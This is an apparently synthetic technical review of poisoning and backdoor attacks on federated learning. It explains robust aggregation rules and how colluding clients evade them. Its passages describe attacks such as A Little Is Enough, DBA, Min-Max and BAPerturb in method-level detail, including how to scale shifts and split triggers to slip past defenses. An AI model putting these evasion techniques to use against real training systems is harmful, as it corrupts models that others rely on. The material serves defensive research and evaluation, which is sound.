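# Colluding-client and multi-round poisoning attacks in federated learning

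## Federated learning, robust aggregation and what the attacker controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only a model update, which is a proposed change to the shared model. A client can be a phone or a bank. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also lists credit-risk prediction at WeBank and a drug-discovery project involving more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

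The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. An attacker who controls some clients can make them send any update. Much of the literature calls these clients "Byzantine", a term from older work on computers that fail in arbitrary ways. The attacker may want the model to be wrong on inputs in general (an untargeted attack), or to give a chosen answer whenever a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor).

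### One training round

In each round, the server sends the current model w to some or all of the clients. Client i starts from w, trains on its own data to get a local model w_i, and returns the update g_i = w_i − w. The server combines these updates into a single update g and sets the new model to w + αg, where α is a learning rate.

The standard way to combine client updates is FedAvg, which averages them, weighting each client by its number of training examples. Many security papers weight all clients equally instead, since a malicious client can lie about how much data it has. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reported that averaging was the only rule that deployed systems used.

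A real update contains one number for every model parameter, but an example with a single parameter shows how one malicious client can distort the average. Suppose five honest clients would send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average and the median are both 1.0. If an attacker takes over the fifth client and sends −50 instead, the average falls to −9.24, while the median falls only to 0.9.

An attacker who knows the other four values can also set the average to an exact value. For example, sending −8.8 makes the average −1, which reverses the training step. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one malicious client can make the result any vector it chooses. A median prevents this because it stays between values that honest clients sent, as long as honest clients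 are the majority.

### The defenses

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Seven defenses recur in the experiments on coordinated attacks:

- Coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the median of the clients' values.
- Trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, and k has to be at least the number of malicious clients.
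- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one client's whole update. With n clients, of which the server assumes f are malicious, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins. The proof requires n > 2f + 2.
- Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so that Krum is the case m = 1. (Some papers describe a variant that runs Krum repeatedly and removes the winner each time.)
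- Norm clipping, or norm bounding, shrinks every update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then averages.
- FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset and has it compute an update of its own. The server weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to that reference, with negative similarities set to zero, and rescales all updates to the reference's length.
- FLAME, a backdoor defense by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, clusters updates by direction and discards those outside the majority cluster. It clips the remaining ones to the median length of all updates and adds random noise to the combined model.

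Applied to the five numbers above, with −50 in place of the fifth, they give:

| Rule | Combined update | Does the server have to assume a number of malicious clients? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −9.24 | No |
| Median | 0.9 | No |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Krum, f = 1 | 0.9 (tied with 1.0) | Yes |
| Multi-Krum, f = 1, m = 4 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Norm clipping, τ = 1.2 | 0.52 | No, but it needs a length threshold |
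| FLTrust, server's own update 1.0 | 1.0 | No, but it needs clean data |
| FLAME, before noise | 0.925 | No, but it needs an honest majority |

The assumed number of malicious clients matters because in practice nobody knows the true number. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses how a wrong guess affects the error. If the guess is too low, the error can be unbounded. For example, if trimmed mean drops two values at each end and three clients send enormous ones, one of the three stays in the average. A guess that is too high is safer but still increases the error. With n clients, f of them malicious and a guess of f̂, the best achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂). For 100 clients with 5 malicious, that ratio is about 0.06 for a correct guess and 0.27 for a guess of 20. Many experiments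 avoid this problem by giving trimmed mean the exact number.

### Honest spread

An update of −50 is easy to spot as an outlier. But honest updates in the same round also differ from one another, because clients hold different data and train on random samples of it. This variation is called the honest spread, and a malicious update that stays inside it does not look like an outlier.

The usual formal guarantee is (f, κ)-robustness. An aggregation rule satisfies it if, whichever n − f of the n clients are honest, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The attacker can therefore still cause some error, but the limit on it depends on how spread out the honest updates are. No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f), a bound that *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) restates for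 the tightest version of the definition. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the bound is one third, so for every rule there is some configuration of updates on which it misses the honest average by almost 0.6 standard deviations in a single round.

Bareilles and colleagues also gave what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. Practitioners already preferred it to Krum. In the same 100-client case, their formulas put Krum's worst-case κ between about 1.6 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's (with m = 80) between about 1.3 and 4.4. These ranges suggest that Multi-Krum is more robust in this case, but they overlap, so they don't prove it.

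Honest updates differ more when data are non-IID, meaning that their distribution varies from client to client. If one phone's owner writes in Spanish and another's in English, their honest updates point in different directions. A rule that discards outliers then discards honest clients as well. On non-IID CIFAR-10 image data split among 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for both the plain average and trimmed mean, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 84.2% for the median. Krum, which keeps only one client's update, reached 46.9%.

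The problem can remain even when clients' data are identically distributed. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) trained on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in the next and so on. With no attacker present, the median and Krum learned the two most common classes and ignored the other eight. In cases like these, a defender who tightens the rule to exclude small malicious errors makes the model worse at recognizing rare classes.

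### Agreement within a round, alignment across rounds

Malicious clients can get past a test that looks for outliers one round at a time in two ways. One is to coordinate within the round. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this defeats a rule that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2, and two malicious clients send −50 and −7.5. The server picks −7.5 because it is exactly the average of all seven values, and the average minimises total squared distance. The −50 update has no chance of being selected, but it pulls the average away from the honest values to the value its partner sends.

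Krum blocks this trick because it scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbours. But colluding clients can improve each other's scores by sending identical updates, which are at distance zero from each other. A Little Is Enough exploits this weakness with a common perturbation small enough to stay within the spread of honest updates.

The other way is to align the errors across rounds. In the earlier median example, four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 0.95. Whatever the fifth client sends, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.0, so the attacker can shift the result from that average by at most 0.05. If the shift has the same sign for 100 rounds, the errors add up to as much as 5, though honest clients would partly correct the drift as the model moved. If the sign is random each round, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about 0.5. A per-round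 test can't distinguish the two cases because the error in each round is 0.05 in both. This motivates defenses with memory, such as worker momentum, where each client sends a running average of its past gradients.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, tried sending scaled random noise and then the reverse of the previous round's global update. Neither did much damage against defenses such as trimmed mean. They suspected that the deviations pointed in different directions in different rounds and so cancelled out. Their attack picks a bad model w′ at the start. In every round, each malicious client sends λ(w′ − w), a magnified step from the current global model w towards w′.

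Most of the named attacks use both agreement and alignment, though researchers disagree about how much alignment the older ones have. Karimireddy and colleagues treat A Little Is Enough as a time-coupled attack, whose small errors accumulate across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, class it among attacks that craft each round's updates independently, so that the updates partly cancel out across rounds. To avoid this, they propose PoisonedFL, which keeps its updates in one direction throughout training.

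### The threat model

Results for these attacks are comparable only when the attackers had similar powers, and the papers differ along four lines.

The most visible factor is the share of clients the attacker controls. Median-type rules and FLAME need this share to be below one half. The FLTrust paper tests shares of up to 60%, which is possible because the server uses its own data, rather than the majority of clients, to decide what counts as normal. Papers also count the share differently. The 20% that Xie and colleagues use is the ratio of fake clients to genuine ones, so fake clients make up one sixth of the total.

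The attacker may take over real clients, which brings their training data along, or add fake ones, which have no genuine data. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes a hybrid in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and uses the generated images as data for many fake clients.

The attacker's knowledge of honest updates ranges from complete to none. Blanchard and colleagues and Karimireddy and colleagues let the attacker see every honest update in the round. This assumption is right for proving that a defense is safe, but it favors the attacker when the goal is to show that an attack works. In the partial-knowledge setting, the attacker sees only the data and updates on the clients it has compromised, and uses them to estimate how much honest updates vary. In Cao and Gong's attack, which uses fake clients,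 the attacker sees only the global models that the server sends to those clients.

The last line is what the attacker knows about the defense. Some attacks optimise against a specific aggregation rule, as the adaptive attacks on FLTrust did, while others must work without knowing which rule the server runs. If a defense has only withstood attackers who don't know it, that is weak evidence that it works. The server is honest across all four lines.

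### Is 20% realistic?

Experiments commonly give the attacker about 20% of the clients. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, point out that in a system of one million clients this means 200,000 devices, which must all stay in contact with the attacker to coordinate.

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the fullest case against assuming that attackers control a large share of clients. Some attack papers assume 25%, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would be 250 million Android phones. The attacker would have to buy and unlock devices at roughly $25 each, rent an undetected botnet, or hijack a popular app, and then update the malicious code whenever the targeted app changes, which is often. Anyone with that much access could earn more from bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit share, but would probably control the server too, in which case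 the threat model no longer applies. Based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, they put the practical ceiling at 0.01% of clients for attackers who manipulate updates directly, and at 0.1% for attackers who can only tamper with the training data. At 0.01%, if each round selects 50 clients, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client.

Their experiments at these levels support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They call even plain averaging "highly robust", but direct manipulation by 0.01% of clients cut its accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a handwriting benchmark. In the same paper, they describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a production system. The evidence of robustness is much stronger for simple robust rules, which in most settings lost less than one percentage point of accuracy even with 1% of clients malicious.

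The cost argument also weakens as systems shrink. At $25 a device, 250 million phones cost over $6 billion, but 200,000 cost $5 million.

Cao and Gong replied that an attacker doesn't need to compromise any real clients. The attacker can use free Android emulators to run many fake clients on one machine, with full control over each and no anti-malware software to evade. With 10% fake clients, their attack reduced accuracy on a dataset of shopping records by 32% against trimmed mean, even though the defender knew the exact number of fakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this possibility by assuming that production systems already block fake accounts. They wrote that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device verification before deploying federated learning.

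The two sides mostly disagree about how good enrolment checks are. Mozaffari and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *Back to the Drawing Board*, accept that nobody can inject fake clients into Gboard or Siri on a large scale, but think that applications built on third-party federated-learning software may well be vulnerable. Mouri and colleagues agree that verification may catch fake clients, so they propose malware that infects real devices and lets each one attack without contacting the others. The attacker would still have to infect 200,000 phones.

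The percentage of malicious clients means something different when the clients are organisations. One fifth of ten hospitals, for example, is two hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their systems. This judgement is about the institutions and does not depend on the aggregation rule.

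## Clients that coordinate within a round: A Little Is Enough and the distributed backdoor attack

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far a shared malicious update can be from the honest average without standing out, and measures the damage it does. The attack makes a small change to every parameter, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs large changes to one or more parameters. The attacker doesn't need to see any honest client's update.

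### Choosing the shift

In each round, the malicious clients train honestly on their own data and pool the results. For each parameter j, the attacker computes the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of these values. Every malicious client then sends μ_j + zσ_j for every parameter, with the same z throughout. A Little Is Enough assumes that all clients' data come from one distribution, so that the malicious clients are representative of the rest.

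The attacker wants z to be large, but small enough that some honest values lie further out. Suppose m of the n clients are malicious. For the malicious value to be the median, at least s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest values have to lie beyond it. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, s is 2. The 24 identical malicious values and the two honest values beyond them make up 26 of the 50, so the median falls on the malicious value.

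There are two formulas for z. The first version of the paper uses the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, (n − s)/n is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives a z of about 1.75. But this formula treats all 50 clients as draws from the normal distribution, when only 26 are honest. About 4% of those 26, or about one client, lie beyond z = 1.75, and the attacker needs two.

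Counting only honest clients gives (n − m − s)/(n − m) = 24/26, or 0.923, and a z of about 1.43. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) restates the algorithm with this second formula, so the conference version probably uses it. The choice matters more when there are fewer attackers. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, z is about 0.47 under the first formula and about 0.25 under the second.

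The experiments used larger shifts than either formula gives. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formulas give z values of about 0.60 and 0.36, but Baruch and colleagues used z = 1.5 on the MNIST handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 they used z = 1 with 20% of clients malicious. The attack still worked because an attacker can do damage without controlling the median.

### Why trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan fail

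The trimmed mean in these experiments is a variant that averages the n − 2m values nearest the median. With 51 clients, 10 of them malicious with z = 1, and normally distributed honest values, the malicious values raise the median to about 0.34σ above the honest mean. The 31 values nearest the median include all ten malicious ones, while most of the honest values that the rule drops are low ones that would have offset the attack. The trimmed mean is therefore about 0.5σ too high, compared with 0.2σ for a plain average of all 51 values.

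Krum measures the squared distance between updates, summed over all parameters. Honest updates scatter around the mean in every parameter, so the squared distance between two of them averages 2Σσ_j². The squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one averages (1 + z²)Σσ_j², which is the same when z = 1, and the distance between a malicious update and its copies is zero. In the 51-client example, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 39 nearest neighbours. The total is roughly 78Σσ_j² for a typical honest update and 60Σσ_j² for a malicious one, so Krum picks the malicious update.

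Bulyan, the strongest defense at the time, was designed to address a weakness in Krum. When a model has many parameters, an attacker can change one of them by a large amount while barely increasing the total distance. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m candidates, then, for each parameter, averages the n − 4m values nearest the median. It requires n ≥ 4m + 3. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Bulyan selects 27 candidates, which can include all 12 malicious updates. If they do, the malicious share rises from 24% to 44% before the second step, which averages only three values per parameter.

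### What the experiments found

Baruch and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 51 clients. Their seven-layer network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of clients malicious and z = 1, accuracy fell under every aggregation rule tested. The reported falls must be relative to the starting accuracy, since the 66% fall under Krum is larger than 59.6%.

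| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

A Little Is Enough reports 20.9% accuracy in a separate run that shifted every client's update by one standard deviation. Krum's accuracy was almost the same, which suggests that it chose a malicious update in nearly every round. Even with 5% of clients malicious, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

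Plain averaging did best against the small shift because honest clients dilute it. But one huge update defeats plain averaging. Baruch and colleagues suggest that the attacker could have one client send such an update, in case the server runs no defense, and use the others for the small shift.

The attack did less damage on MNIST, where accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 77.8% even when every client shifted its parameters by 1.5 standard deviations. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) makes the stronger claim that fewer than 25% of clients can cut accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

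The attacker can also use this range of undetected changes to plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a model on images containing the trigger, with a penalty for moving parameters away from the honest mean, and then clamps each parameter to within zσ_j of that mean. The trigger was a white 5-by-5-pixel square, the attacker controlled 12 of the 51 clients, and z was 0.2. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of triggered images under trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81%, 95% and 84% respectively. Under plain averaging, it worked on 37% of triggered MNIST images and 7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

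The paper's abstract says the backdoors didn't hurt accuracy. This is true of MNIST, where accuracy fell by less than one point, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6%. The operator of a server training a new model might not notice the drop, since they wouldn't know what accuracy to expect.

The proofs for rules like Krum assume that honest updates vary little compared with the size of the training signal. "A Little Is Enough" gives evidence that this assumption fails on ordinary image data, even when every client's data come from the same distribution. A NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, since defenses fail when their assumptions do, but whether the assumption holds on real data is an empirical question.

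### Other ways to choose a shared shift

When honest updates vary a lot, a small update in the wrong direction can reverse training. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used this to break the coordinate-wise median and Krum. In their attack, inner product manipulation, malicious clients try to make the inner product of the combined update and the honest average negative, so that the step makes the model worse.

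Suppose five honest clients send −1, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, which average 0.1. Two malicious clients each send −0.1, the honest average with its sign reversed. The median of the seven values is now −0.1, and Krum also picks −0.1, because the two copies are identical and have honest values close by on both sides. Both malicious values are well inside the honest range. The plain average stays positive, at about 0.04.

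Three later attacks optimise the size of the shift instead of deriving it from a normal distribution:

- The Fang attack looks for the largest shift against the honest direction that a particular aggregation rule will still accept, so the attacker has to know the rule.
- Min-Max makes the shift as large as possible while keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
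- Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all honest ones, which can't exceed the largest such sum for an honest update.

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) retested several of these attacks and added a new one, BAPerturb. The attacker uses the previous round's global update as an estimate of the centre of the honest updates, looks for an update that points in a similar direction but is at least a minimum distance away, then flips the signs of some parameters. The search depends on whether the defense discards suspicious updates or only reduces their weight, so the attacker has to know or guess which kind of defense the server uses.

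They simulated 1,000 clients, and the server sampled 10% of them in each of 2,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, where an error of 90% is no better than guessing, the final error rates under eight of their 13 aggregation rules were as follows.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68% | 52% | 90% | 90% |
| Median | 74% | 11% | 75% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
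| Multi-Krum | 83% | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Bulyan | 64% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| FoolsGold | 12% | 12% | 12% | 90% |
| RoseAgg | 39% | 32% | 42% | 20% |
| FLAME | 15% | 15% | 15% | 18% |

These results confirm that A Little Is Enough still defeats the classical rules on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and random sampling of clients. On MNIST it had almost no effect, and error stayed below 7% under all 13 rules. Of the rules in the table, FLAME resisted it best, but FedPerturb, another attack in the same experiments, raised FLAME's error to 77%. Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controls less than half of the clients, so we can't tell from these results how many clients any of these attacks needs.

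FoolsGold kept the error at 12% under A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum, probably because it penalizes identical updates. It sums each client's updates since training began, compares the sums by cosine similarity, and gives less weight to clients whose sums point in nearly the same direction. This assumes that honest clients with different data send updates in different directions, while clients working for one attacker keep sending updates in the same direction. In A Little Is Enough, all malicious clients send the same vector, which helps them against Krum but makes them easy for FoolsGold to detect. BAPerturb starts its search from a different update for each malicious client, and FoolsGold fails against it.

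### The distributed backdoor attack

Clients that plant a backdoor together have the same difficulty, because training on one trigger for one target label tends to make their updates alike. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving each malicious client a different piece of the trigger. On MNIST, the full trigger is four short white bars in the top-left corner of an image. Each of four clients adds its own bar to 20 of the 64 images in every training batch and labels those images "2". At test time the attacker uses all four bars together, a pattern no client trained on.

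The paper that introduced this distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, compared it with an attack by a single client that trains on all four bars, with about the same total number of altered pixels. When the attackers took part in every round, DBA had the higher success rate on all four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the larger image set Tiny-ImageNet, and loan records. In the other setting, each attacker sent one greatly enlarged update and then stopped, which tests how long the backdoor lasts. After 50 rounds on MNIST, DBA still worked on 89% of triggered images, against 21% for the single attacker.

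DBA also did better than the single attacker against two robust rules. The first was RFA, which approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds under RFA, while DBA succeeded. DBA's updates were closer to the geometric median on every dataset. On MNIST, their average distances ranged from 1.0 to 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the single attacker. Distances varied widely from round to round, so the ranges for the two attacks overlap.

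The second was FoolsGold. By round 30 on MNIST, DBA had a success rate of 91.55% and the single attacker 2.91%. Splitting the trigger should weaken FoolsGold's signal, since clients that learn different patterns change the model in somewhat different ways, but they still share a target label, which keeps their updates partly alike. On MNIST, FoolsGold gave all four DBA clients almost full weight. On CIFAR-10, it gave three of them weights of only 0.26 to 0.37, while the single attacker, with no accomplices sending similar updates, got 0.79. DBA still outperformed the single attacker because its four weights added up to 1.82. Xie, Huang and colleagues give this explanation, which depends on the number of attackers rather than on the split.

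Multi-Krum and Bulyan resisted the attacks better. Under Multi-Krum, DBA worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet but did poorly on the other two datasets. Under Bulyan, it worked only on CIFAR-10. The single attacker failed on all four datasets under both defenses.

### The split or the number of attackers?

Each of these comparisons is between three or four malicious clients and one. When attackers join every round, four of the ten participants on the image datasets are malicious under DBA, compared with one under the single-trigger attack. An appendix to the DBA paper partly corrects for this by letting the single attacker inject four times, with a quarter of the poisoned examples each time. DBA then did better on MNIST and the loan data, and worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

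Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, ran the missing comparison, in which four clients each train on the complete trigger. They sampled ten of 100 clients per round and compared this setup with one attacker using the full trigger and with four attackers using one piece each. Going from one attacker to four raised the success rate in every configuration and random seed, by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points on average in the main experiment. Splitting the trigger among the same four clients had a much smaller effect. With DBA's layout on CIFAR-10, the split and full triggers had almost equal success rates when the attack ended, but the split trigger's rate was 10 to 17 points lower after 100 further honest rounds.

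They also reproduced the original result with enlarged updates. After 100 honest rounds, DBA retained 8.5 points more success than one attacker injecting once, as the DBA paper had reported. But four clients with the full trigger retained 22.8 points more, and one attacker injecting four times came within 6.1 points of those four clients. Most of DBA's advantage therefore came from injecting four times.

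The split didn't help against aggregation defenses either. On CIFAR-10, success rates at the end of the attack were:

| Defense | Four clients, full trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Norm clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |

It is still unclear whether splitting a trigger hides collusion from a similarity test, because these defenses do not include FoolsGold. The experiments used only image triggers and five seeds per configuration, but adding attackers had such a consistent effect that more seeds are unlikely to reverse it.

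Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart. With one piece in each corner of the image, the split trigger beat the full one on CIFAR-10 by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds. Neural Cleanse, a repair method that reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them, left the split backdoor with 58% success and the full-trigger one with 35%. The DBA paper, by contrast, had found that pieces in the four corners gave low success on all its image datasets. Its tests used greatly enlarged updates, whereas the corner tests by Lian and colleagues used ordinary ones. This may explain the disagreement, but neither paper tested it.

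The two papers also disagree about what the model learns. In the DBA paper's worked examples on MNIST, no single piece of the trigger changed the prediction, but the four together did. Lian and colleagues found that when a model is trained on pieces, the best single piece usually works almost as well as the full trigger, with a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate. For models trained on the full trigger, the median was 19%. A defender who removes the full pattern should therefore check the pieces too. None of the 15 papers they examined that use DBA as a test checked them, although in Lian and colleagues' own repair experiments, no piece still worked once the full trigger had stopped working.

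Some systems have no central server, and clients exchange models with their neighbours in a network. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, found that DBA's success in such systems depends on the attackers' positions in the network. Attackers can't choose their positions, so the proposed attack first maps the network and then adapts to it.

### Collusion without a split trigger

Colluding clients can also plant a backdoor without dividing the trigger, and Lian and colleagues catalogue several such attacks from 2024 and 2025. In CollaPois, the attacker gives all malicious clients the same backdoored model to steer towards. DMBA gives each client its own trigger and target label, which makes the attacker's task harder because several backdoors must share one model's capacity. CoBA optimises a common trigger and constrains the malicious models to look ordinary. With the attacker controlling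 20% of clients, CoBA's reported success rate was still above 60% after 100 rounds without an attack.

IoT CBA, an attack by Lian and colleagues on networks of connected devices, coordinates the updates themselves. A malicious coordinator changes them so that each becomes shorter while their sum stays the same. Suppose two clients would send (2, 2) and (2, −2), each of length 2.8. If both send (2, 0) instead, the lengths fall to 2 and the sum is still (4, 0). A norm limit of 2 would have shortened the original updates but doesn't change the new ones, so the attack keeps its full strength. The coordinator needs a channel to every malicious client in every round, and all of them must take part in the same round, which is hard to arrange when the server samples clients at random.

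This trick works less well against checks on the combined update or the resulting model's behavior, because the attacker has disguised only the individual updates. Lian and colleagues found that such checks remain largely untested against attacks that preserve the sum of the updates.

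## Small errors that add up over many rounds: why defenses need memory, and how one with memory was attacked

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if the server ignores which client sent which update, no aggregation rule can fully stop small aligned errors from adding up across rounds. They proposed a defense that uses each client's history. A later attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), exploits the part of that defense an attacker can predict.

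### An error that more training doesn't remove

Suppose the model has a single parameter x and the loss is μx²/2, where the curvature μ determines how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum at x = 0. The gradient is μx, so honest training moves x towards zero. If an attacker shifts the combined gradient by a constant b, training stops at a distance b/μ from the minimum, where the loss is b²/(2μ) above its lowest value.

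Let σ be the standard deviation of honest gradients and δ the malicious share of clients. In the worst case, no aggregation rule can keep the shift below the order of √δ·σ, which is about 0.45 when δ = 0.2 and σ = 1. With μ = 0.1, a shift of that size makes the model stop about 4.5 from the minimum, with an excess loss of 1, and further training doesn't bring it closer.

The error of any permutation-invariant method stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ. A method is permutation-invariant if shuffling the clients' identities within each round doesn't change its output, as with the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

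The proof compares two situations that such a method can't tell apart. In the first, every client is honest, but each has a 4% chance per round of drawing a rare example that shifts its gradient by −5. The average shift is −0.2, so with μ = 0.1 the true minimum is at x = 2. In the second, honest clients never see such examples, the true minimum is at x = 0, and 24% of clients are malicious. In each round, about 4% of all clients, all of them malicious, send gradients shifted by −5 to match the first situation, and the other malicious clients behave honestly.

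A server that ignores client identities receives the same gradients in both cases, so it can't determine whether to move to 2 or to 0. If it settles on 1, the excess loss is 0.05 either way. A server that tracks identities can eventually distinguish the two cases, because in the second case the shifted gradients always come from the same 24% of clients.

This is a worst-case result, meaning that every permutation-invariant method fails on some problem. The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious clients, where t is the number of rounds. With 20% of clients malicious and 1,000 rounds, that means about 160 clients in total. Karimireddy and colleagues say that attackers can make these methods "diverge", but for a fixed μ the theorem shows only that some error never vanishes. The bound grows without limit only as μ approaches zero.

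### Worker momentum and centered clipping

In worker momentum, each client i keeps a running average m_i of its gradients. The average starts at zero, and in each round the client replaces it with (1 − β)g_i + βm_i, where g_i is the newest gradient. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. The server combines the clients' averages with a robust rule and updates the model with the result.

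Averaging reduces independent noise but leaves a constant shift unchanged. The standard deviation of an honest client's noise falls to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) of its original value, which is 0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.07 for β = 0.99. At β = 0.9, a constant malicious shift of one original standard deviation is therefore 4.4 of the reduced standard deviations from the honest mean, and looks like an outlier.

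The attacker can respond by shrinking the shift to fit the smaller spread. The shift is then as hard to detect as before, but only 0.23 times as large. In the quadratic example, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the shift, so it falls from 1 to about 0.05.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the remaining error goes to zero if the learning rate shrinks and β moves closer to 1 as the planned training gets longer. Their bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds is proportional to √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T), ignoring constants and smaller terms. With 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound as it would with no attacker. Adding clients helps little, because the δ term depends only on the malicious share.

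The proof works with any aggregation rule that is robust enough, and the paper proposes centered clipping. The server subtracts the previous round's aggregate v from each client's m_i, shrinks any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average of the resulting differences to v.

For example, suppose v is 0.95, τ is 0.5, and five clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −50. The first four differences from v cancel out. The fifth shrinks from −50.95 to −0.5, which contributes −0.1 to the average, so the new aggregate is 0.85. Because the server doesn't discard any client's update, rare examples still count. The median and Krum learned only two classes on the imbalanced digits, but centered clipping did not have this problem.

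Centered clipping uses the previous aggregate but is still permutation-invariant on its own, since it keeps no record of individual clients. This limitation showed in the CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 clients, where every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack when used without momentum. Adding momentum improved nearly all of them, and centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attacker, both under this attack and under inner product manipulation.

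It is unclear how many clients were malicious in the test of the A Little Is Enough attack. The main text gives 5, with 11 only for inner product manipulation, but the appendix gives 11 for all attacks. The appendix also gives a shift of z ≈ 1.06, which matches the attack's formula for 11 malicious clients. For 5, the formula would give about 0.25. The test therefore probably used 11, which would make it harder than the main text suggests.

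*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment in which 5 of 25 clients were malicious. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, centered clipping with τ = 1 reached 37% accuracy without momentum, 80% with momentum β = 0.9 and 85% with β = 0.99. Trimmed mean rose from 50% to 72% and then 83% at the same settings. The geometric-median rule RFA stayed at 32% with β = 0.9 and reached 72% only with β = 0.99.

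The server can also apply momentum itself, using past aggregates. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that this improved most robust rules on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The geometric median gained over 25% on Fashion-MNIST under an attack in which malicious clients copy one honest client. When the system also added noise for privacy, turning off server momentum reduced performance by more than 30% in the worst cases. But server momentum doesn't track individual clients, so the lower bound still applies.

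### What changes when the server samples clients

The theory behind worker momentum assumes that the same clients stay malicious throughout, that every client takes part in every round, and that all clients' data come from one distribution. Systems that sample a few clients per round fit none of these assumptions well.

If a different group of clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker can't keep returning under new names. But even with fixed identities, sampling changes the malicious share from round to round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, malicious clients will be the majority in about one round in 250. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 98%.

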